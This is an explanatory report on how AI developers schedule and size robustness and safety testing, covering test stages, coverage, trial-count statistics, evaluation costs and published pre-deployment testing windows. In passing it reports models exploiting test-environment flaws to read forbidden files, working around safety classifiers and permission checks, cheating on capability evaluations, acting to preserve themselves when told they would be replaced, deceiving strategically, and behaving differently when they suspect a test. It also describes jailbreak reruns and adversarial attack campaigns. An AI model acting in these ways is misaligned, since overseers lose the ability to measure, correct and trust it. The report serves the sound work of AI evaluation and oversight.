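# Scheduling robustness and safety testing in AI development

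## What does robustness and safety testing involve, and where does it fall in AI development?

AI developers test their systems to learn how they fail before customers or attackers find out. Scheduling that work means deciding which tests to run when, how long to allow for them, and what happens to the release date if they overrun or reveal a problem. A small company adding a chatbot to its website faces these decisions, and so do the few companies, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, that train the most capable models. For both, many of the most important tests need the finished system, which exists only near the end of the project.

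### Reliability, robustness and safety

Take an airline's customer-service assistant, built on a language model, that can look up bookings, change them and issue refunds.

Reliability testing measures how often a system fails over repeated use under stated conditions. For example, a tester sends the assistant the same valid refund request many times and counts how often it pays the right amount. The test needs repeated runs because a language model can behave differently on identical requests. If the assistant gets a refund right 90% of the time, and the runs are independent, it will get five in a row right only about 59% of the time.

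Robustness testing checks whether the system still behaves acceptably on unusual, shifted or hostile inputs. For a booking assistant, the tester rewords the request, writes it in another language, or makes the booking database time out halfway through, then checks whether the assistant recovers or pays twice.

Safety testing checks whether a system can cause or enable serious harm, and whether its safeguards work. The tester now poses as a fraudster trying to get a stranger's ticket refunded to a new card, to see whether the identity check and the refund limit hold. A general-purpose model could cause or enable many more kinds of harm. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, includes tests of whether the model could help someone make a known chemical or biological weapon.

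The categories overlap (the fraudster's message is also a hostile input), but each needs its own measurements. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, developed some using a benchmark very similar to the airline example, in which a model deals with simulated customers. They ran every task five times and scored consistency as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded. Five successes out of five score 1, and four out of five score 0.36. Five failures also score 1, because the formula measures only repeatability, and accuracy is reported separately. To measure robustness to rewording, they divided accuracy on paraphrased instructions by accuracy on the originals, so a fall from 90% to 72% scores 0.8. Their safety score is 1 minus the product of the probability of breaking a rule and the average severity of violations. They kept it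 out of the overall average because averaging could make a system that is safe 99% of the time and catastrophic the other 1% look fine.

Across 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation. Most of the models handled broken tools well, but some still had trouble with reworded instructions. Rabanser and colleagues call all of this "reliability", and their "safety" is narrower than the meaning above because they left out deliberate attacks. Checking the tests themselves also takes time, which matters for scheduling. The researchers used only 26 of the benchmark's 50 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24.

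### What can be tested at each stage

At the requirements stage, the team has no system to run, but it can decide what counts as a failure and write test cases for it. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Australian Government AI technical standard* (2025), a guide for agencies that build or buy AI, suggests designing test cases from the requirements before anyone implements data or models. It also suggests comparing the system with whatever it replaces. An airline, for example, could measure how often its human staff get refunds wrong and use that error rate as the one its assistant has to beat.

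Next, testers can check the data for outdated refund policies, past conversations that don't represent the customers the assistant will meet, and test material that has slipped into the training set. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum* (2026), which covers AI agents (systems that take actions through software tools), forbids agencies to go beyond early design or experiments until they have confirmed data quality, governance and security. This rule is a gate, a decision point that a system may pass only if it meets stated conditions. Testers can't yet check the system's behaviour at this stage. For large models, even the data check is partial. The *Outline* (2025) for a testing standard from NIST, the US standards institute, notes that a training set may be unavailable or too big to review.

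Pretraining is the long first phase of training, in which a model learns general patterns from a very large body of text. Developers save checkpoints along the way and can test each one for knowledge and skills, including dangerous skills. They learn much less about whether the finished product will refuse a fraudster, because refusals and politeness come mostly from later training and the airline's refund tool is not yet attached.

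In later training, the developer turns the pretrained model into an assistant that follows instructions, uses tools and declines some requests, which makes thorough behavioural testing possible. Anthropic also keeps a "helpful-only" version without safeguards. Testing this version shows what the model can do, and comparing it with the ordinary version shows how much of that the safeguards stop. Further training can change either result, so a good result on one checkpoint may not hold for the next. The most important results come from the release candidate, the version the developer intends to release unless testing finds a reason to change it. Anthropic reports results from the final snapshots unless it notes otherwise.

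External evaluators (outside organisations that test a developer's model) may work on several versions during this period. One evaluator saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files it should not have been able to access. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity.

Internal deployment, in which a developer uses a model for its own work, exposes the model to real tasks and long sessions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long-running tasks. Limited internal use revealed failures that earlier evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from those failures, added monitoring of the model's full sequence of actions, and then restored limited access. Rare behaviour is especially hard to catch before internal deployment. Anthropic's internal monitoring caught Mythos 5.1 working around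 safety classifiers or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. If a behaviour occurs in one of every 10,000 runs, a test of 1,000 runs has about a 10% chance of showing at least one case.

Internal use can do damage, though, so some safety tests have to come before it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* says that the earlier work of developing and testing models inside the company also becomes riskier as the models become more capable.

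At release, the team can try the system on a small share of real customers and compare it with the old version. It cannot yet observe slow changes, such as a new fare policy or a trick that fraudsters take months to discover, so monitoring has to catch those. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, treat test evidence as valid only while the conditions behind it stay materially the same, and call for retesting the affected parts whenever a prompt, policy, model or tool changes. However, monitoring finds failures after they have happened. Pan, Hong and Xie also cite Air Canada's chatbot, which gave a customer inaccurate information about bereavement fares in a live service.

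The Australian standard divides development a little differently, with no separate pretraining stage, since few agencies pretrain anything. These are some of its testing provisions:

| Stage in the standard | Agencies must | Agencies should |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Assess possible harms; choose metrics | Revisit the metrics as the project moves on |
| Data | Keep test data separate from training data | Profile the data and fix quality problems |
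| Train | Set assessment criteria; evaluate for bias | Compare several trained models |
| Evaluate | Inject faults; stress-test over an extended period; try the system with varied users | Define how to measure coverage; attack the system; retest after changes |
| Integrate | (no requirements) | Choose tests for the working environment; automate them |
| Deploy | Roll out in phases; verify readiness | Rehearse in a copy of the live environment; prepare a rollback |
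| Monitor | Test periodically; watch safety, reliability and drift | Set alerts; feed findings back into development |

The standard requires stress testing but only recommends adversarial testing, in which people try to break the system's security and privacy protections. This seems backwards, or at least too lenient, for an assistant that handles money. The standard also doesn't specify how long "an extended period" is, so a project manager still has to estimate the duration.

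### Training a model and building on someone else's

A company that trains a model can test at every stage above. The airline more likely rents a model from such a company, so it never sees the pretraining checkpoints. Its own testing starts when it sets requirements and chooses a supplier.

According to NIST, a model's developer understands the model deeply but is unlikely to know how resellers and end users will use it, while the end user knows the context but lacks the technical insight. NIST's definitions of verification and validation reflect this difference. Verification checks a system against its specification, which a developer can do alone, while validation checks it against an intended use, which requires knowing that use. For example, Anthropic can test whether Claude resists manipulation in general, but only the airline can test whether Claude applies the airline's rule on missed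 connections.

For agents, Australia's Digital Transformation Agency requires evaluation of whether the agent picks the right tool and passes accurate parameters to it. In an airline's refund assistant, one of those parameters is the refund amount. The product team has to do this testing even if the supplier has thoroughly tested the underlying model. Formal testing may have to start late, because a purchased system may first need to be installed in the buyer's own environment. If the supplier updates the model automatically, the airline's test results go out of date at a time the airline doesn't control. The Australian standard advises agencies to understand such updates and any option to disable them.

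### Test coverage

Test coverage is the share of the relevant behaviours, conditions and risks that the tests examine. Programmers use a simple version called line coverage. If the payment code behind the assistant has 1,000 lines and the tests execute 850, line coverage is 85%. This is a weak measure, since a line can run during a test and still be wrong, but the total number of lines is not in dispute.

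For a language model, there is no such total to measure test coverage against. The program that runs the model is fairly short, and most of it executes on every request, so line coverage would be high after a single question. The inputs are what vary, and nobody can list them all. If a refund request is described by just ten features with four possible values each (such as fare type, language and reason for cancelling), there are 4¹⁰ combinations, more than a million, even with the same wording. The Digital Transformation Agency says that full coverage may not be viable and suggests sampling systematically from the combinations.

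For a product with a narrow job, a team can measure test coverage as the share of written requirements that its tests cover. *Prompt Coverage Adequacy*, a 2026 paper, automates the count. A language model processes a test together with the requirements, and the method computes the test's entropy, which is roughly how uncertain the model's predictions of the test's text are. The method then emphasises one requirement and computes the entropy again. If the entropy falls by more than a set threshold, the method counts that requirement as covered. A team whose tests cover 17 of 20 requirements can report 85% coverage, but someone chose those 20 requirements, and a risk that nobody wrote down does not lower the score.

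A general-purpose model has an open-ended list of uses, so some researchers have looked inside the network for a total against which to measure test coverage. *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026) examines measures based on which of a model's artificial neurons the tests activate. Adversarial inputs raised these measures significantly more than benign ones did, which is encouraging, but activating a neuron does not amount to checking a behaviour. *RACC* (2026) uses a model's internal representations to judge the coverage of safety tests. It was tested only on models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, and the paper leaves open whether the approach extends to much larger ones. A team that rents a model normally cannot see its internals.

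Even a very large test set can leave important gaps. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (2025) used concepts extracted from a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, to map what benchmarks cover. In LMSYS Chatbot Arena, a popular chatbot benchmark, step-by-step mathematics was among the best-covered concepts, and the refusal of inappropriate requests was among the worst. A coverage percentage for a general-purpose model therefore means little without a list of what the tests were supposed to cover. NIST's draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) leaves that list to each organisation and offers a four-stage method for building a custom assessment from the organisation's objectives.

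### A final phase, or testing throughout

Here are two versions of a hypothetical schedule for the airline's assistant. Both assume the same work on the product and enough staff to test while others build.

| Weeks | Testing as a final phase | Testing spread over the project |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Write requirements | Write requirements and test cases |
| 3–4 | Prepare data | Prepare and check data |
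| 5–10 | Build the assistant | Build it, testing each weekly version |
| 11–12 | Write test cases, set up the test environment | Test the release candidate in full |
| 13 | Begin testing the release candidate | Fix and retest |
| 14–15 | Finish testing | Release to a small share of customers |
| 16–17 | Fix and retest | Release to everyone; monitor |
| 18 | Release to everyone | Keep monitoring |

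The critical path is the chain of tasks that sets the finish date. In the final-phase plan, every task is on it, because the team cannot test until it has written the tests, and does not write them until it has built the assistant. A week's delay in any task therefore delays the release by a week. In the other plan, the test cases are not due until the first weekly version appears in week 5 or 6, so they can run late without delaying anything else. The team also finds problems with the refund policy in, say, week 6 instead of week 14, when it could only delay the release or release a faulty assistant.

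The extra staff cost money, and without them building would slow down. Early testing also does not remove the need for a test at the end. The Digital Transformation Agency calls for continuous testing, but it reserves the term "formal testing" for tests of a fixed, numbered version that are used to decide whether to deploy it. Formal testing needs a testing window, a period in which testers can use the version before anyone makes that decision. The window for a release candidate cannot open until the candidate exists, so it stays on the critical path in both plans.

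The testing window ends with a gate, where the developer decides whether the system can move to the next stage. For example, Rabanser and colleagues describe a company that requires minimum scores for consistency and predictability before it moves a customer-service agent from a closed pilot to live use. A developer can also decide not to proceed. Anthropic decided against general release of Claude Mythos Preview after seeing the large increase in its capabilities, and instead gave the model to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity work.

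## How much time does adequate testing take?

Testing time depends mostly on how rare a failure the developer wants to rule out and how long each trial lasts. A few hundred short trials, which may take an afternoon, can rule out with reasonable confidence a failure that happens once in a hundred runs. Ruling out a one-in-a-thousand failure in a two-hour task takes about five days, even with 50 copies of the system running around the clock. If the developer finds something to fix, they have to repeat much of the testing.

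### The steps of a test campaign

A campaign runs from choosing the risks to retesting the repaired system. The steps depend on each other roughly like this:

| Step | Has to wait for | Can overlap with |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the risks | A description of the system and its users | Building the system |
| Design or adapt tests | The list of risks | Building the system |
| Build tools, such as a test environment and an automatic grader | A first draft of the tests | Building the system; writing more tests |
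| Elicit abilities | Working tools and a version to try them on | Work on other risks |
| Run the tests | The release candidate and final settings | Other runs, if there are enough machines |
| Check the tests for faults | The first transcripts | The rest of the run |
| Analyse the results | Checked results | Runs for other risks |
| Fix the model | A diagnosed failure | Planning the retest |
| Retest | The fixed version | Other retests |

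The first three steps don't need a finished system, so a team can complete them before the testing window opens, but they can be slow. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) estimate that each task in *TasteVal*, a benchmark of how well models design machine-learning experiments, took 30 hours to design and build, or 240 hours for all eight. Tests also become less useful as models improve. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228, and raised the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. This made the estimates for recent models more precise. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the uncertainty range fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times.

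Elicitation means getting a model to show the most it can do, so that a test does not understate its abilities. Testers try different prompts, tools and settings, and they have to finish before the reported run begins. *Best Practice*, a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, recommends dividing the test items into three separate sets. Out of 100 items, a team might use 3 to get familiar with the model, 72 to tune the prompts and settings, and 25 for the result it reports. If the team tuned and reported on the same items, the score would partly reflect how well it had fitted its prompts to them. Separating the items avoids this, but in this example it leaves only a quarter of them for the final result.

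The guide also advises testers to alternate small debugging runs with larger ones until the setup works, and only then launch the full run. They should keep reading transcripts during the full run. If a language model does the grading, people need to check a representative sample of its grades.

Skipping these checks can make a result useless. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* describes how cheating affected METR's measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. METR estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, about 71 hours if METR excluded the runs with cheating, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR did not consider any of these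 figures robust.

### The rule of three

The length of the run itself is the easiest part to calculate. Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that n trials in a row all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. This result, called the rule of three, is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n independent trials without a failure.

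The rule of three is a rough approximation when n is small. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026), a paper about when to let AI agents act without human approval, uses the exact formula and gives a bound of 25.9% after ten clean approvals, where the rule of three would give 30%. Ten clean runs are therefore compatible with a system that fails a quarter of the time. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates exactly how many clean trials are needed to bound the failure rate at lower levels: 299 for 1 in 100, 2,995 for 1 in 1,000, and 29,956 for 1 in 10,000.

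Suppose the airline from the previous section wants its assistant to work through the backlog of refund claims after a day of cancelled flights. A session lasts two hours and fails if anyone gets the wrong amount. The airline wants to show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, so it needs about 3,000 sessions without a failure. With 50 running at once, the testing takes 60 batches of two hours, or 120 hours.

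If the testing window is three days, only 36 batches fit, or 1,800 sessions, and the bound weakens to 1 in 600. The assistant is no worse than before, but the airline has less evidence about it. If setting up the test environment takes the first day, only 1,200 sessions fit and the bound weakens to 1 in 400.

Whether 1 in 1,000 is good enough depends on how much the airline will use the assistant. At that rate, 20,000 sessions a year would produce about 20 with a wrong payment. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* similarly warns that an agent with a failure rate of 1 in 200 actions has a 99.3% chance of failing at least once in 1,000 unattended actions.

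### One fix and a full retest

The calculation so far assumes no failures. Suppose one session pays a customer twice. The team finishes the 120-hour run to catch any other failures, spends two days on a fix, and repeats the whole run on the fixed version. The total is 120 + 48 + 120 = 288 hours, or 12 days. The original 3,000 sessions don't count towards the new bound because they tested a different version.

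Planning for at least one failure is sensible, even when the system is good. An assistant that fails on average once in 3,000 sessions is three times better than the airline's target, yet it has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 3,000 sessions. To have a 90% chance of no failures in that many sessions, it would need a true failure rate of about 1 in 28,500.

The airline could instead decide in advance to tolerate one failure, but it would then need about 4,740 sessions, or 190 hours of testing, to support the same claim. *CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on certifying the reliability of automated control policies, shows that the required number of trials grows rapidly as the observed failure rate approaches the permitted one. It suggests adding trials only while a pass still looks feasible. This saves time on candidates that are unlikely to pass, but the stopping rule must be set before testing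 starts. A team that keeps running trials until the results look good can no longer claim 95% confidence.

A full retest is not always necessary. If the fix is a line of ordinary code that blocks a second payment on the same booking, the airline may be able to rerun only the tests that involve payments. If the fix is further training, it could change the model's behaviour anywhere, so a partial retest is much harder to justify. To retest the safeguards on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reran jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) from earlier testing periods, then ran new rounds of automated attacks. Rerunning known attacks is relatively quick, but it only shows whether those attacks still work. The new attacks are meant to find weaknesses that the fix left or created.

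Measuring how much a fix has helped takes even longer. According to Kaur, an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5% requires about 3,679 trials on each version. Bounding one version's rate below 1% needs only 299 trials without a failure.

A testing budget also has to cover some retesting after release, since later changes make results out of date. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an accurate audit conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks.

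### Where the rule of three fails

The formula treats every trial as an independent draw from the conditions the system will meet in use. Test sets often break this assumption, because testers write many variations on a few templates. If the assistant mishandles one version of a request, it will probably mishandle similar ones.

Kaur corrects for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of trials in each family and ρ is the correlation between them. Suppose the airline builds its 3,000 sessions from 120 cancelled flights, with 25 variations on each. With a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 3.4. The 3,000 sessions are then worth about 880 independent ones, and the bound is roughly 1 in 290 instead of 1 in 1,000. (This is an approximation; Kaur recommends modelling the dependence directly when it is large.)

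For the same reason, readers can't simply put the numbers in developers' safety reports into the formula. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined results of zero or nearly zero in several of these reports. OpenAI's result came from repeated attempts at a single task. Anthropic counted challenges, with up to 30 attempts at each. In a report on Google's Gemini, a challenge counted as solved if any of 5 to 30 attempts succeeded. None of these figures is a count of independent trials.

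Unrepresentative tests are a more serious problem, because running more trials doesn't fix them. Kaur compared two popular sets of harmful requests with 9,089 queries from real users. The test prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as they were to the real queries. A clean result on these test sets is therefore weak evidence of how a model will behave with ordinary customers. The comparison doesn't show whether the test sets resemble real attacks, because the queries came from ordinary use.

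The formula also fails for hostile users, because they don't choose their inputs at random. If one unusual phrase gets the assistant to send a refund to the wrong card, random testing might produce that phrase once in 10,000 sessions, but a fraudster who discovers it will use it every time.

Testers skilled at attacking models can search for such phrases deliberately, but Kaur points out that an expert who sends 100 messages, adapting each to the last reply, has completed only one trial. That trial can be very informative. Suppose an attack campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and only 10% of acceptable ones. In Kaur's calculation, one failed campaign is then as reassuring as about 4,400 clean results from a fixed set of prompts, when the question is whether the harm rate is 1 in 1,000 or half that. These percentages are illustrative, and to estimate the 90% figure a team has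 to try the campaign on a model it already knows is unsafe, which also takes time. For rare and deliberate harms, an attack campaign still looks like a better use of a short testing window than thousands more routine prompts.

Finally, some models recognise that they are being tested and behave differently. If the assistant is more careful whenever it notices the test environment, running 30,000 clean sessions instead of 3,000 does not remove that bias. The International Network's guide recommends reporting any signs of this in the transcripts, and adds that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

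### How long individual tests take

Published evaluations give some idea of actual durations. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on a platform for sharing AI models, collects figures for several tests of AI agents. The first three rows below use those figures. The last is for Claude Opus 5.5, the best performer in TasteVal, which Jaffe and Sherburn ran six times on each of seven tasks. (It refused the eighth.)

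| Test | Size | Run one at a time | Run all at once | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research problems | 7 problems, up to 8 hours each | 56 hours | 8 hours | $140–840 |
| PaperBench: replicating research papers | 20 papers, 12 hours each | 10 days | 12 hours | $9,500 |
| MLE-bench: machine-learning competitions | 75 competitions, 24 hours each | 75 days | 1 day | $5,500 |
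| TasteVal: designing experiments | 42 runs, up to 120 hours each | 210 days | 5 days | $11,800 |

The PaperBench and MLE-bench costs are for early OpenAI reasoning models, so a current model could cost more or less. The times leave out preparation, grading and fault-checking. Repeating tests also multiplies the cost. Hugging Face reports that testing nine models on nine benchmarks for one leaderboard cost about $40,000, and estimates that running everything eight times to measure reliability would cost about $320,000.

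Runs that fail can cost more than runs that succeed, because the model keeps trying until it gives up or reaches a limit. *AutoformBench* (2026) tested nine models on putting advanced mathematics into a form a computer can check. Its 3,069 runs cost $125,606, with an average of about $57 for each failed run and $28 for each successful one. A team that bases its budget on a few easy successes will probably run out of money.

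A more expensive test can take less time. *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026) had six models play 68 rounds each of a guessing game. GPT-5.6 Sol was the most expensive at $120.60 and finished in 3.9 hours, while Grok 4.6 cost $70.02 and took 25.3 hours. The whole study cost only $363, and time was a tighter constraint than money. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, but it gives no exact times because these vary widely with the provider and setup. A project manager is better off timing a small trial run on the actual setup than relying on a figure from another report.

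### What automation and more computing can shorten

Extra machines help most when a test consists of many separate trials. With 500 copies of the assistant instead of 50, the airline's 120-hour run takes 12 hours. With 3,000 copies it takes two hours, which is the minimum because each session lasts that long. The airline would also need 3,000 working copies of its booking system.

Cutting each trial short is riskier, especially in tests for dangerous abilities. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that models completed more and longer cyber tasks when testers gave them larger budgets of tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. In one set of cyber tasks, about 8% were solved only when the budget was at least 10 million tokens. When the budget rose from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the length of cyber task that the leading models could complete 80% of the time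 rose from roughly two hours to 14 hours.

Several short attempts cannot fully replace a long one. Jaffe and Sherburn explain that a longer run gives the model more rounds of learning from its results, while extra machines only allow more experiments in each round. AISI runs its simulated attack on a company network ten times per model, with up to 100 million tokens per run. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model that AISI tested completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. A team that capped every run at 10 million tokens to save time might have concluded that none of these models could complete the attack.

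Software can also stop a test early once the answer is clear. AISI's *Optimal stopping* describes a tool that ends sampling when an estimate is precise enough or has stopped changing. In trials on public benchmarks, it cut the number of planned runs by 57% to 97% without affecting the estimated scores. However, the tool requires more data when the estimated success rate is below 1%, because a single rare success may be what the evaluator is looking for. The savings are therefore likely to be smallest in tests for rare, serious problems.

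Developers can also shorten the test itself. *A2Eval* (2026) used AI agents to assemble and run a smaller evaluation of models for robots, which cut the time for one large model from 412.9 hours to 89.4 on eight graphics processors. Hugging Face reports that researchers have reduced the computing needed for some question-and-answer benchmarks by a factor of 100 to 200 while keeping the models in nearly the same order. For agents, the best reductions were only by a factor of 2 to 3.5. Ranking models correctly is also much easier than finding a failure that occurs once in 1,000 runs, so a shortened test may identify the better of two assistants but miss a fault they share.

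Expert work is harder to speed up. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, says in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that manual adversarial testing takes substantial time and resources. People who combine skill at elicitation with deep knowledge of a field such as biosecurity are also scarce, and a developer can rent more processors much faster than it can find more of these people.

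Comparisons with human performance are slow too. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts and paid each for 4 to 16 hours of background reading before the task began. An expert attempt cost $9,123 on average, compared with $282 for a run of Claude Opus 5.5. Developers can collect this kind of baseline before the release candidate exists, because the experts work without the model. But a human uplift study measures whether a model makes people better at a task, so at least some participants need access to the model, and more computing power would not make them work faster.

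Some failures take calendar time to appear, such as customers gradually ceasing to check the assistant's refunds. Simulations can replace part of that time. For example, OpenAI examined GPT-6 Astra's behaviour in a simulation using more than 54,000 internal tasks from Codex, its coding tool. Such a simulation can compress months of past work into a short test, but it can't include a trick that nobody has thought of yet.

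### What short and long windows allow

External evaluators face all these constraints, usually with less preparation time and less knowledge of the model than the developer has. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) compares what evaluators can do in testing periods of different lengths. The comparison is a reasoned argument based on published reports, existing standards and discussions with experts, not an experiment in which evaluators tested the same model for different lengths of time.

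They argue that evaluators with one to three weeks can often find only obvious vulnerabilities. Evaluators can use public benchmarks, existing prompts and basic adversarial testing to get a rough idea of what the model can do. They usually lack time to design new tests, adapt old ones, build the software that lets a model act as an agent, or rerun tests that failed for technical reasons. Elicitation therefore tends to be shallow, and a reassuring result deserves less confidence.

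A longer window, such as the 20 business days in the EU's code of practice, gives evaluators time to do that work and to repeat tests for more reliable statistics. Charnock and colleagues expect this to reveal more vulnerabilities and hidden abilities. They assume staffing stays the same, so a longer window also means more hours of expert work. Adding people to a short window might therefore provide some of the same benefit, if the evaluator could find them.

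The airline example broadly supports their argument. Its 120-hour run fits into one week, and the run, fix and retest fit into two, but only if the tests and tools are ready on the first day. An evaluator with a well-maintained set of tests can therefore learn much more in a short testing period than one that has to build them first.

Long testing windows also have drawbacks. They require the developer's staff to support and oversee the evaluation for longer, and they may delay the release. The model may also change so much during the window that the results no longer describe the released version. Evaluators can reduce this problem by preparing their tests on an earlier version and saving the final runs for the release candidate, if the schedule leaves enough time for them.

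## How much testing time have recent AI models received?

Published figures suggest that external evaluators usually had between three working days and three weeks to test the leading models of 2025 and early 2026. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts about seven months before it released GPT-4 in March 2023. Testing windows are clearly short now, but it is harder to tell how much they have shrunk, because the published figures measure different things and many evaluations have no published figure.

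### The published figures

A "one-week window" can mean that an evaluator could use the model for a week, spent a week testing it, or first got access a week before release. The UK's AISI got access to Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Monday 22 September 2025, and Anthropic released the model the following Monday. That left AISI five working days to run its tests and write a summary for Anthropic to publish.

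miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* (2026) collects the publicly stated durations. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research for it, and the author added spot checks and corrections and advises readers to check the original sources. In the table below, the rows for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 agree with Anthropic's system cards, and METR's own report confirms the four weeks for GPT-5. The row for Claude Sonnet 4 comes from Charnock and colleagues. The other rows rely on the compilation's quotations from developers and evaluators. A dash marks a missing figure.

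| Model and release | Evaluator | First access to release | Length of access | Time spent testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Recruited experts | About 7 months from the start of recruiting | – | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, February 2024 | External groups | – | "A number of weeks" | – |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Recruited experts | About 2.5 months | Early March to late June, partly after release | – |
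| o1-mini, September 2024 | METR | 15 days | – | 12 days |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 9 days | – | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | – | 7 days | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | – | – | Mostly one week |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | – | – | 15 days or three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4, May 2025 | External evaluators | – | 1 week | – |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 4 weeks | – | 3 weeks |
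| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | AISI | 7 days | Under a week | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | Apollo Research | – | Under a week | – |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 15 days | – | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AISI | At least 11 days | – | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | CAISI | – | One week | At least 2–3 days of adversarial testing |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AISI | – | – | 3 working days |
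| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | – | One week | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Apollo Research | 12 days | – | Less than 12 days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | – | – | 8 days |

(CAISI is the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Apollo Research tests models for deception and similar behaviour, and SecureBio tests them for biological risks.)

Some of these figures are uncertain. For o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI's system card gives 15 days and METR's report gives three weeks, perhaps because OpenAI and METR counted from different starting points. METR's *Evaluation reports* dates the Claude 3.7 report to 4 April 2025, well after the model's release in February, so some of that week's work may also have come after release.

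Developers also had little time to act on the results. METR had preliminary results for GPT-5 six days before its release, and for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max five days before. AISI's eight days with Claude Opus 4.5 ended about four days before release. The airline in the previous section needed seven days for one fix and a full retest. If any of these evaluators had found a serious fault near the end of its testing, the developer would probably have had to delay the release to fix it and have the same evaluator retest the model.

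### GPT-5: three weeks

METR received its first checkpoint of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025, 20 working days before the release on 7 August. It assessed whether the model could cause a catastrophe in any of three ways, including by automating AI research and by "rogue replication", in which a model copies itself and operates outside anyone's control. METR relied mainly on its time-horizon tests, which estimate the length of the tasks a model can complete.

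A low score on such a test is reassuring only if the model performed as well as it could. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning helped establish that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. The review also found many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" made METR more confident that the measurements were not misleading.

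METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, told the AI newsletter Transformer that OpenAI had given evaluators much more access than usual. She says in its article *GPT-5 is no slowdown* that this access and better evaluation methods allowed a more meaningful evaluation than METR had managed for past models.

By contrast, METR had access to GPT-4.5 for seven days. It thought the model was unlikely to pose large risks, but explained that this belief came mainly from its general understanding of what the model could and couldn't do. Its preliminary tests were merely consistent with that belief, whereas for GPT-5 the evidence came from the evaluation itself. The GPT-5 evaluation also had the advantage of access to the model's reasoning and OpenAI's answers. Without them, a three-week evaluation would have been weaker, and METR might have learned a good deal from one week with both.

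Even so, METR did not assess GPT-5's alignment, its usefulness for biological or chemical weapons, its persuasiveness or other kinds of misuse. METR also thought developers should ideally do this kind of evaluation before or during training and adapt it to their training plans. A longer testing window just before release would not have made that possible.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5: about a week

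AISI and Apollo both called their findings on Claude Sonnet 4.5 preliminary, and Anthropic acknowledged that it had asked for their summaries "on fairly short notice".

AISI examined how the model behaved when it discovered, or was told, that it would be replaced. The model acted to preserve its current state 1.9 times less often than Claude Sonnet 4 and 3.3 times less often than Claude Opus 4.1. But AISI cautioned that its absolute numbers did not indicate how often this would happen in ordinary use. It had only begun to validate the results, by changing important features of the scenarios, and was still working to make the tests more realistic and rigorous.

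Apollo found no strategic deception by Sonnet 4.5 in its tests, compared with rates of up to 12% for other models. But Sonnet 4.5 also referred unambiguously to being tested 58% of the time, against 22% for Opus 4.1. In at least some cases, it was more likely to behave honestly when its reasoning showed that it suspected a test. Apollo could not rule out that this suspicion partly explained the absence of deception.

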